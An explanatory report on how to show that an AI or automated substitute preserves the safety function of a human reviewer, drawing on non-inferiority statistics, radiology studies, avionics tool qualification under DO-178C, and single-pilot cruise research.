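# Evidence that an AI substitute preserves the safety function of a human reviewer

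## What a reviewer's safety function is and how equivalence is measured

A human reviewer checks an item or an action before it takes effect. Examples include a radiologist reading an X-ray, an inspector walking a railway line, and a programmer reading a colleague's code before it ships. Organisations have begun to hand such checks to automated systems. More and more of these systems are AI models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Even if the reviewer was slow, expensive or bored, the review provided protection, and whoever removes the reviewer needs reason to believe that the protection remains.

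The methods for defining a reviewer's safety function and measuring equivalence come mostly from two fields. Safety engineers have long specified what a protective device must do and how often it is allowed to fail. Medical statisticians have developed ways to show that a new treatment is not materially worse than an old one. Most of these methods can be applied to AI reviewers, although neither field developed them for that purpose.

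### What the person was doing

When a pharmacist spots that a child's prescription has a dose ten times too high, keeps the medicine behind the counter and rings the doctor, she detects, stops and escalates the error. She also has effects that rarely appear in a job description. People with forged prescriptions tend to avoid a counter where somebody reads them, and she may notice that a customer is slurring his words, which no dose table covers. Software that compares doses with a table could detect wrong doses better than she does without anyone ringing the doctor.

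Engineers call this protective role a safety function. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major chemical hazards, defines it as preventing a hazard, or detecting its onset and then acting to end it or limit the damage. Detection alone does not meet the definition. Where the action depends on a human operator, HSE counts the operator as a part of the safety system that, like a valve or sensor, has a probability of failure.

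In its overview of the safety standard 61508, IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, separates what a safety function has to do from how likely it is to do it. One of its examples is a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and that must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. The pharmacist's function, written in the same way, might be that no medicine above the maximum dose leaves the counter until a doctor has confirmed it, in at least 99 cases out of 100. An evaluator can test a substitute against that requirement, whereas "checks prescriptions" is too vague to test.

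The distinction between the task and the function matters most where the task is easy to imitate. A radiologist's task is to read scans, and the safety function is that fewer people go home with an undetected cancer. An AI could match a radiologist's reports line by line and still lose part of that function, for instance because nobody decided who phones the patient's doctor when the AI flags something urgent. Such gaps are common in ordinary engineering. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which attributed 44% primarily to the specification and another 20% to changes made after commissioning.

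### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and escape rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, 100 of which are dangerous. A human reviewer misses 20 of the dangerous items, while an AI misses 10. For simplicity, assume both wrongly stop 495 of the 9,900 harmless items.

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer lets through, here 20% for the person and 10% for the AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks or flags, here 5% for both. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. The escape rate is the share of all items that are harmful and get through the whole pipeline. If no other check follows, it equals the proportion of harmful items times the miss rate, which is 1% × 20% = 0.2% for the person and 1% × 10% = 0.1% for the AI. If another check follows, the escape rate also depends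 on whether the two checks tend to miss the same items (correlated errors).

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed (of 100) | 20 | 10 |
| Gravest items missed (of 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Escape rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all items judged correctly) | 94.85% | 94.95% |

Accuracy, which vendors like to quote, is nearly worthless here because most items are harmless. Passing all 10,000 items without review would give 99% accuracy, higher than either reviewer in the table, but a miss rate of 100%.

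The miss rate is a better measure, but it doesn't reflect the difference in the second row. The AI's ten misses include all five of the gravest items, say the ones that would kill somebody, while the person caught all five. If an ordinary miss counts as one unit of harm and a grave miss as *w* units, the person's misses total 20 units and the AI's total 5 + 5*w*. The AI therefore does more harm if a grave miss is more than three times as bad as an ordinary one. For most hazards that justify employing a reviewer, the ratio is far higher than three.

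*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a Danish study, found a milder version of the same pattern in real data. It used chest X-rays of 1,961 patients from four hospitals. Two specialists had labelled 1,231 of these as remarkable, and the hospitals' own radiology reports had missed 158 of those. The researchers tuned a commercial AI tool so that it also missed exactly 158. A radiologist then graded the seriousness of each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the reports. The AI had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14, a difference unlikely to be chance (P = .01). The reports had more trivial misses, 100 against 80.

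A finding counted as "critical" if, for example, the grader would phone the referring doctor at once, according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Plesner's explanation is that radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation when they read an image, and the AI did not. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A single radiologist did the grading.

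The AI had no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports once its overall miss rate was down to 4.6%, roughly a third of the reports' 12.8%. Lowering the miss rate increased false alarms, which left more X-rays for a person to read. The tool could clear 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays at a 2% miss rate, but only 24.5% at 0.1%. An AI with the same miss rate as the radiologists was therefore a worse safeguard, while one with a much lower miss rate was at least as good by this measure and still reduced their work.

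The miss rate is hard to observe in a running pipeline because nobody knows how many harmful items got through. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a study in which an AI checked 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. It flagged a discrepancy in 5,289 of them. Two rounds of human checking confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses, which is about 0.14% of all the images and one confirmed miss for about every 150 flags. The 0.14% is a lower bound on the escape rate, since the count excludes anything that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked. Converting it into a miss rate would require knowing how many of the 25,104 images held a relevant finding.

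### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between a substitute and a person does not show that they are equivalent, though it is commonly taken to. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives the standard warning, using a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins as its example. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although its own sample size calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A small enough study will miss almost any difference. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that misreadings of non-significant results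 were still common.

The same error can occur when comparing reviewers. If a person misses 10 of 100 harmful items and an AI misses 15 of another 100, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +14. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 14, so the AI could be missing 14 more harmful items in every hundred than the person, which would be a substantial loss of the safety function.

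The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test the starting assumption is that the substitute is worse by at least some margin, the largest loss anyone is prepared to accept, and the data must rule that out. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out the procedure for medicines. In terms of reviewers it runs:

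1. Fix the margin.
2. Measure both miss rates and subtract the person's from the AI's.
3. Calculate the 95% confidence interval of that difference.
4. Accept the AI as non-inferior only if the upper end of the interval lies below the margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the company's AI fails because the upper end of the interval is 14 points. It would fail even if it had missed 10 items, as the person did, because with so few items the upper end would still be about 8. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the upper end drops below 2 points only when each has judged about 1,730 harmful items. If 1 item in 100 is harmful, each reviewer would have to judge about 173,000 items of ordinary traffic. Test sets therefore usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than ordinary traffic does. Giving both reviewers the same items can reduce the number needed, since the calculation then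 depends on the items where they disagree.

An AI can pass a non-inferiority test and still be demonstrably worse than the person it replaces. As FDA points out for drugs, this happens when the whole confidence interval lies between zero and the margin. An AI can also pass while missing the most serious items, because the test compares only overall miss rates. In the worked example with 10,000 items, the AI's miss rate is 10 points lower than the person's, with an interval from roughly −20 to just under 0 if the two are treated as separate samples. The AI would pass with any margin, even though it missed every one of the gravest items. An organisation that cares about those items has to test them separately or weight misses by severity, and has to decide on this before it sees the results.

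FDA also warns that sloppy work in a non-inferiority trial shrinks the difference between the two arms and can produce a false pass. In an ordinary trial, sloppy work tends to hide a real benefit, so the sponsor has a reason to be careful. A reviewer test can go wrong in a similar way. The person and the AI will look alike if all the harmful items are obvious, because both catch everything, or if the labels are partly random, because both look equally bad.

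### Who sets the margin, and when

FDA distinguishes two margins. The larger, M1, is the whole effect of the existing treatment; a drug that stays within it has some effect, but perhaps very little. The smaller, M2, is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. For reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, past trials showed that the older drug streptokinase lowered mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points. FDA decided that a successor must keep half of this effect, so the trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial ruled this out, and FDA approved reteplase.

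Setting the margin at half the old treatment's effect does not work for reviewers. The person in the worked example catches 80 of 100 harmful items, so half the effect would be a margin of 40 points, which would allow an AI that misses 59. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that a large effect in the old treatment does not make a large loss acceptable. The draft also extends the method to safety, where the task is to rule out an unacceptable rise in the risk of harm, while FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness. A reviewer's margin is closer to EMA's safety case, and it has to be based on the harm the extra misses would do.

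Choosing the margin is therefore a decision about acceptable harm, and it should be made by the people who answer for the harm or would suffer it, not by the vendor or the department that saves money by using the substitute. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is limited. The margin should be set in writing before the comparison. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing it afterwards, because nobody can then show convincingly that the results did not guide the choice. It also rejects choosing a margin because a trial of affordable size can meet it, and widening the margin at the planning stage because the new treatment is expected to have other advantages. The second practice is a particular risk with AI reviewers, where the expected advantage is nearly always cost or speed.

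In a 2026 conference talk, Patrick Phillips called the margin "essentially arbitrary" and said that in practice it is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. His criticism has some merit, because no formula converts missed cancers into a percentage margin, and writing the margin down can make a negotiated figure look scientific. But any replacement involves this negotiation, and fixing the number in advance at least lets an outsider see how much loss the organisation agreed to.

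### When the AI has missed nothing

A substitute that catches every harmful item in a test is still unlikely to have a true miss rate of zero, but a simple formula estimates how high the rate might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* harmful items in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took this rule from the statistician James Hanley and recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

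If a reviewer catches all 300 harmful items in a test, the result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmful items without a miss. A single miss among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Only harmful items count toward these totals, and if 1 in 100 items of ordinary traffic is harmful, 300 items contain about three. The test items must also resemble those the reviewer will meet later, which the calculation assumes. For failures that have to be very rare, the number of test items needed soon becomes unmanageable.

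The bound also applies to people. The person in the worked example caught all five of the gravest items, but five is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% on the miss rate. The shortcut is also unsuitable for ranking two reviewers. An AI that misses none of 300 items has a limit of 1% and a person who misses none of 100 has a limit of 3%, entirely because the tests differ in size. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule is deliberately pessimistic and can mislead decision makers who use it to compare options.

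### Choosing a baseline

A non-inferiority test compares the substitute with a human reviewer, so someone must choose what level of human performance to use as the baseline. One option is the performance that the organisation's procedures assume. HSE's figures are of this kind. They put a typical operator's rate of failing to take the correct action in a well-designed system at 1 in 10, and the lowest rate anyone may claim at 1 in 100, which requires exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. Another option is measured performance, such as the 12.8% miss rate in the Danish radiology reports. The third is to drop the human comparison and set an absolute target from the risk that society will tolerate. In one of IEC's examples, a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years, and a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

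The choice of baseline can decide whether an AI passes. If a firm's manual assumes that its inspectors miss 1 defect in 100, but an audit shows that they miss 12, an AI that misses 5 does better than the inspectors and much worse than the manual assumes. The measured baseline is usually the most accurate description of what the organisation is giving up, but it rewards neglect, because the worse the firm has let its inspectors become, the easier they are to replace. US drug regulations, as quoted by FDA, state that similarity between two drugs can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". In the same way, if people approve everything, an AI that approves everything is non-inferior to them. Where measurement shows that the person was hardly protecting anyone, only an absolute target makes sense.

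Measured performance also depends on the conditions of the test. In screening, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, and the evidence review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) suggests that reading mostly normal images may itself lead radiologists to miss more abnormalities. A radiologist may therefore perform better on a test with many abnormal images than in routine work, so researchers should record which setting a comparison used.

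### Safety cases

In safety engineering, all of this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries adopted it. A safety case usually has a claim ("the AI misses no more dangerous items than the inspectors did"), evidence (test results, logs) and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. When something changes, they identify which parts of the argument it affects, which is called change-impact analysis. The constant danger is what critics call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision that has already been made.

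*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared review by two people with review by a person and an AI. Two people had scored each bid for government contracts; in a pilot, the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the human-AI pairs were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases and the human pairs in 3.0%. With an acceptance threshold of 5%, Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system as a partial replacement.

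A gap of 0.2 points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. The researchers applied the threshold to the 2.8% itself, whereas a non-inferiority test would apply it to the upper confidence limit of the difference between the pairs. A margin of 5 points on that difference would have let inconsistency rise from 3% to nearly 8%. The larger problem is that no correct scores existed, so the researchers measured agreement, and two reviewers who overlook the same flaw in a bid still agree. To learn whether the second reviewer's protection was preserved, they would have needed to plant known flaws in bids and count how many each pair let through.

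## Avionics: software tools that replace human verification

Aviation probably has the most explicit rule of any industry on replacing a human check with software. The rule is in DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. DO-178C lists the checks that a developer must make on the requirements, design, code and tests, and people do many of these checks by reading. When a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of them and nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer must qualify the tool by showing that it provides "confidence at least equivalent to that of the process(es) eliminated, reduced, or automated".

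According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, verifying the output in this wording means putting it through the standard's verification process, so an engineer who skims the tool's report has not verified it. The wording also compares the tool with the process, not with the people who carried it out. The baseline is in effect the performance that the procedure assumes, so nobody has to measure how many errors the human reviewers caught or set a margin.

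The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C and its companion document on tools, DO-330, as one way to satisfy the regulations. A company may propose another method, which leaves some room for methods better suited to learned components.

### How much evidence a tool needs

The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on how critical the flight software is and on what an error in the tool could do to it. DO-178C gives flight software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. That level and the tool's role determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

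| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the tool's result also justifies cutting some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error in the check that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

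A program that generates flight-control code meets criterion 1, because a bug in it can put an error directly into the flight software. Its makers have to develop it with much the same rigour as the flight software.

Criterion 2 applies when a team uses a tool to replace one check and also cites its output as a reason to reduce another. Suppose a code analyser takes over the search for arithmetic overflows, and the team then cites its clean report to justify running fewer tests with extreme inputs. A single mistake in the analyser would defeat both safeguards. For software at levels A and B, the analyser therefore moves up to TQL-4, which requires some evidence about how its makers developed it.

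A tool that only takes over a reviewer's check meets criterion 3. It stays at TQL-5 even when the software it checks could bring down an aircraft. At TQL-5, the developer has to show what the tool does but not how it was built. This leniency depends on the other safeguards staying in place, since the remaining reviews and tests can still catch an error that the tool misses.

### A tool that checks code against a coding standard

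Coding standards ban constructions that tend to cause bugs. Many forbid a function from calling itself, for example, because a long chain of such calls can exhaust the computer's memory. An engineer can enforce the standard by reading the code with a checklist. Suppose a company wants an analysis tool to replace her review for level A software.

1. The company identifies which check the tool will replace. DO-178C lists conformance to coding standards separately from other properties of the code, such as whether it implements its requirements. Only the conformance check passes to the tool.
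2. The company picks the criterion. The tool cannot change the code and its report will not excuse any other check, so criterion 3 applies and the level is TQL-5.
3. The company writes tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do for this particular user. Perhaps the tool can handle 34 of the 40 rules in the coding standard. For each of the 34, the requirements specify what the tool must flag, in which version of the programming language and with which settings. A rule such as "comments must explain the purpose of the code" stays with a person.
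4. Engineers write tests for each rule, using code that breaks it and code that respects it. For the ban on functions that call themselves, they would include two functions that call each other, and a function that reaches itself through a pointer. If the tool overlooks the pointer, the company narrows the requirement and has a person check pointers.
5. Engineers run the tests with the tool version, settings and operating system that the project will use, and keep the results for the certification authority.

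The company needs to qualify only the features it uses. Parasoft, which sells a code-checking tool, offers a kit that limits qualification to those features.

These tests are good evidence because a rule-based checker applies the same written instructions to every function, so a few awkward examples per rule reveal a lot about how it will treat other code. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide from another vendor, describes automated tools as potentially more reliable than people. This is very likely true for a rule like the ban on functions that call themselves, because the tool checks the end of a long file the same way it checks the start.

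A qualified tool can still miss errors that the engineer it replaces might have caught. While checking for banned constructions, she might notice that a formula has the wrong sign, and qualification does not test the tool for that. The standard covers this loss only because it requires other reviews and tests to check formulas, and those continue. Because the standard already splits the reviewer's work into separate objectives, a developer can hand one to a tool and see which remain. There is no such list of objectives when a reviewer is told only to "look over the document".

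### Change-impact analysis

Repeating every check each time approved software is modified would be very expensive, so developers use change-impact analysis to decide which checks to repeat. The FAA expects this analysis to determine how extensive a modification is, what it affects, and which verification will show that the software still performs its intended function.

Suppose a manufacturer decides that an aircraft's low-fuel warning should come on at 800 kg instead of 600 kg.

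1. Engineers identify the change, here one number in one requirement.
2. They trace it. DO-178C has developers keep records that link each requirement to the design, code and tests that belong to it. The engineers follow these links from the changed requirement to the detailed design of the warning, then to the line of code that holds the threshold, then to the tests that simulate falling fuel.
3. They look for effects that the links do not show. Another function, say one that suggests airports for a diversion, may read the same threshold. Changes can also alter timing or memory use.
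4. They repeat the affected verification. Somebody reviews the new requirement and code, and the team reruns the fuel tests with the new expected value. It also reruns the diversion tests.
5. They summarise the analysis in the certification documents.

The cabin pressure software shares nothing with the fuel warning, so the manufacturer keeps the old evidence for the pressure software. All the savings come from conclusions like this, which are safe only if engineers know what each part of the software is for and how one part can influence another.

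Similarly, if a previously qualified verification tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA calls for a tool change-impact analysis and new verification. For example, if a new release of the coding-standard checker changed only the rule about functions that call themselves, the company would repeat the tests for that rule and any others that share code with it.

### The same steps with a language model

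Suppose the company wants a large language model, instead of an engineer, to check requirements for ambiguity, contradictions and omissions before design begins.

The model is easy to classify. Its only possible failure is to miss errors, so it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. The level depends on the tool's role, not on how predictable the tool is. The model's opaque training is not a formal obstacle either, because TQL-5 requires no evidence about how a tool was developed. The first difficulty is with the tool operational requirements.

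Engineers can specify and test a requirement such as "flag the word 'promptly' when no time limit follows", but a simple word search could do that. The company wants the model to catch harder errors, such as a clear sentence that has a valve close when the system needs it to open. No one can list in advance every way a requirement can be wrong. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, says more generally that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. The human reviewer never had a complete specification either, and the company relied on her training and judgement instead.

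A test also shows less about a model than about a rule-based checker. A model that catches the valve error in one wording may miss it in another, so each test only samples its behaviour. Even a perfect score on planted errors therefore gives only an upper limit on the miss rate, and only for similar errors.

Another problem is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same requirement may get a warning on one run and none on the next. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, allowed developers to qualify only tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In the car industry, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe a tool at the chip company NVIDIA that uses language models to review software requirements. They say its lack of reproducibility conflicts with ISO 26262, the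 functional safety standard for cars.

Variation between runs is the easiest of these failures to reduce. A company that runs its own fixed copy of a model can turn off random sampling and get nearly the same output each time it submits the same input. This doesn't make the model more accurate. It can still miss the same error every time, and changing one word in a requirement may still change the verdict.

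Engineers cannot complete a change-impact analysis of the model because they cannot trace a change to the functions it affects. Suppose the supplier retrains the model because it kept missing errors in timing requirements. Retraining can change billions of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and no record links any of them to a function such as detecting that two requirements use different units. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned aviation standard for machine learning, states that the detailed design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. Engineers therefore cannot conclude that the model still detects mismatched units, and they have to repeat every test. A new prompt can have equally wide effects.

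Repeating every test is less of a burden than it sounds, since a computer can run a few thousand planted errors overnight. The company needs a good set of planted errors in the first place, though, and without complete requirements it cannot tell how much the set leaves out. There is also a practical trap. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, the company may not know that there is a change to analyse. (US regulators of medical devices have a different approach to updates, which is to approve a planned range of them in advance.)

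### Four language models reviewing assurance cases

Safety arguments are harder to review than single requirements. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tried language models on assurance cases, which include safety cases but can also argue that a system is secure or reliable. Human review of these documents has known weaknesses. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers may have to spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment mainly on presentation. A substitute might therefore match them without performing very well.

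The researchers collected published assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, all written by people in a standard diagram notation that links claims to evidence. They converted the diagrams into structured text and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models applied four criteria from the notation's own standard:

- whether a reader can connect each claim to its evidence
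- whether the structure is sound, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims
- whether the wording is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument is sufficient and withstands counter-arguments

Each model scored a case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions that broke the review into steps, and the same steps with a worked example. In the step-by-step versions, the model had to list each issue, explain it and suggest a fix. The researchers assessed how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and sorted the models' strengths and weaknesses into topics.

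Most of the models reviewed relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But the models sometimes hallucinated, and some of their comments were too generic to help the people who wrote the cases. Yu and colleagues concluded that language models can assist human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

That conclusion is sensible, but the measurements could not have supported the opposite one, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the one flaw that would cause an accident. To test for this, researchers would have to plant known flaws, as with the government bids, and count how many the model and experienced reviewers each miss. Much stronger models have appeared since the study, so the complaint about generic comments may be out of date.

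### Standards in progress

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that relies less on tracing and more on performance. Developers would set requirements for a model's performance and the quality of its data, with thresholds for acceptable error. This approach would suit a machine-learning reviewer, for which the obvious requirement is a maximum miss rate.

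The draft covers models inside aircraft and air traffic systems, though, not models that check documents during development. As of August 2025 the first issue was also limited to supervised learning (training on labelled examples), to models that do not change in service, and to software at level C or below. It would probably exclude large language models even on board an aircraft, since most of their training uses unlabelled text. A first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety that is not specific to aviation. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, so aviation may end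 up borrowing a method from outside the field.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA is addressing tools separately. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists "Trustworthy AI tools" beside the rulemaking, as part of a programme that runs from 2024 to 2027. Developers are already building AI tools for certification work. Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026.

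### Using a model without qualifying it

A company does not have to qualify a model if somebody verifies its output, or if the model only adds findings to a review that people still carry out in full. EASA similarly wrote, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

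Verification is practical when a model writes code, because people and tests can examine the code, but it is much less practical when a model reviews. An engineer can check each of the model's warnings, but when the model reports no problem, the engineer can verify this only by reviewing the requirement again, which is the work the company hoped to save. The problems the model missed are also in these requirements. The exemption for verified output is therefore of little use to a company that wants to replace a reviewer.

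Mathematical proof is a partial exception. A model could write a proof that a piece of code never divides by zero, and a conventional, qualified checker could confirm it. But a proof cannot establish whether a requirement describes what the aircraft needs.

A tool that only adds findings to human review is easier to defend. If engineers keep reviewing as carefully as before, the further errors it points out can only lower the escape rate. Di Miscio and Saracino take this approach with NVIDIA's tool, which flags problems but cannot edit requirements. They recommend tuning such tools to err toward false alarms rather than misses. They expect NVIDIA's tool to fall into ISO 26262's lowest tool confidence level, which requires no qualification, and they rule out using it as the only evidence that requirements are adequate.

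The low classification assumes that people and later checks will catch most of what the model misses. Yet the same presentation lists complacency as a risk, because an engineer who sees a clean report may read less closely. EASA also warns that operators may trust an AI system too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If engineers become less careful, the company has reduced a human check without deciding to, and under DO-178C's rule the tool would need qualification. The company could monitor this by occasionally planting errors and tracking how many the engineers find. It could also have engineers write down their own findings before they see the model's.

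The pressure to rely on the model will probably grow. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that tens of millions of document pairs need comparing, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand. The model removes no protection from pairs that nobody ever compared. But Di Miscio and Saracino also want today's AI reviewers to become the safety net once AI starts generating documents such as requirements. The model's misses would then matter far more, and if similar models do the writing and the reviewing, they may well share blind spots.

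## Airliners: removing the second pilot during cruise

An airliner's second pilot listens for misheard radio instructions, questions the captain's choice of airport and notices when the captain has stopped answering. This work is not divided into separate objectives the way code reviews are under DO-178C. When aircraft manufacturers proposed that one pilot fly alone for part of a long flight, researchers therefore first had to establish what the other pilot contributed.

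Under the proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would fly the take-off and landing. During cruise, one would stay at the controls while the other rested or slept for two to two and a half hours at a time. European rules, as EASA summarises them, require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service. An existing exception lets a tired pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Manufacturers want to go further and reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights need.

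EASA's test was an "equivalent level of safety", meaning that flights with a lone pilot on duty during cruise must be at least as safe as flights with two pilots on duty throughout. Automation and procedures would replace the second pilot. The autopilot would stay on, new systems would reduce the workload and detect if the pilot had fallen ill, and the pilots would hold set briefings before and after each rest. None of this required machine learning, although a camera system that recognises drowsiness might well use it.

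### Listing what the second pilot does

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents a study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR. The researchers first described two-pilot flying as a set of scenarios covering coordination, control of the aircraft, the flight path and emergencies. For each of 25 scenarios, they then asked what would change with one pilot at the controls and what would have to make up for the change.

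An unexpected change in airspeed during eMCO means that the autopilot, which is always on, has disconnected, has the wrong setting or has failed. The pilot must correct the speed at once and wake the colleague. The same fault may set off other alerts, which makes it harder to find the right procedure. In a normal crew, the second pilot would check the diagnosis and each action. Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalence with a normal crew in this scenario requires a system or procedure that does this checking.

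The table gives some of the functions that this exercise brought out.

| What the second pilot does | Proposed replacement | Assessment by Zon and Roelen |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the other pilot's actions and decisions | Software for predictable tasks, self-checking for the rest | No general replacement exists |
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, activity monitors, visits by cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a colleague |
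| Helps to avoid another aircraft | Autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre | Pilot only has to monitor, but may be startled |
| Shares the work in an emergency | More automation, and waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
| Takes over during a toilet break | Waking the resting pilot | Healthy pilots need a break about every two hours |

Some of these functions, such as covering a toilet break, would be easy to leave out of a specification. The scenarios also reveal new hazards. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The aircraft can start an emergency descent by itself, but the resting pilot might still have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask within 15 seconds.

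The method finds only the functions that somebody thinks to put in a scenario, and it does not measure how well the second pilot performs them. To assess the pilot's performance, the researchers used a survey, older studies and two simulator experiments.

### Cross-checking in the A350 simulator

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain was always the resting pilot, but he left the simulator rather than sleeping. After the lone pilot called him back, he was supposed to wait 15 minutes before touching anything or joining in decisions, to simulate recovering from sleep.

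In the first scenario, a passenger falls ill off the coast of Portugal, seems to recover and then needs a hospital urgently. Meanwhile, bad weather closes Lisbon airport, and the notice reaches the cockpit while the captain is away. In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheats and another loses fluid between Scotland and Iceland, just as the captain sits down again.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain. Crews later changed four of those choices. One first officer chose Lisbon because he had overlooked the closure. He noticed the mistake only while explaining his decision after the captain returned, and the crew went to Faro instead. The detour would have added a few minutes, but Niedermeier and Buch point out that the consequences could have been worse if he had noticed during the approach.

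A computer could have caught this error by comparing the chosen airport with the list of closures, and several pilots asked for a system that suggests suitable airports. But the first officer found the error himself, without the captain checking a list, because he had to justify his choice to someone. An automated check designed around known errors would not necessarily replace that conversation.

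An automated alarm did catch another slip, alerting a pilot at once when he accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. Zon and Roelen also accept that aircraft systems could cross-check some predictable tasks. But they say that current technology cannot do so for every task and decision, and that a lone pilot who checks his own work risks repeating his errors.

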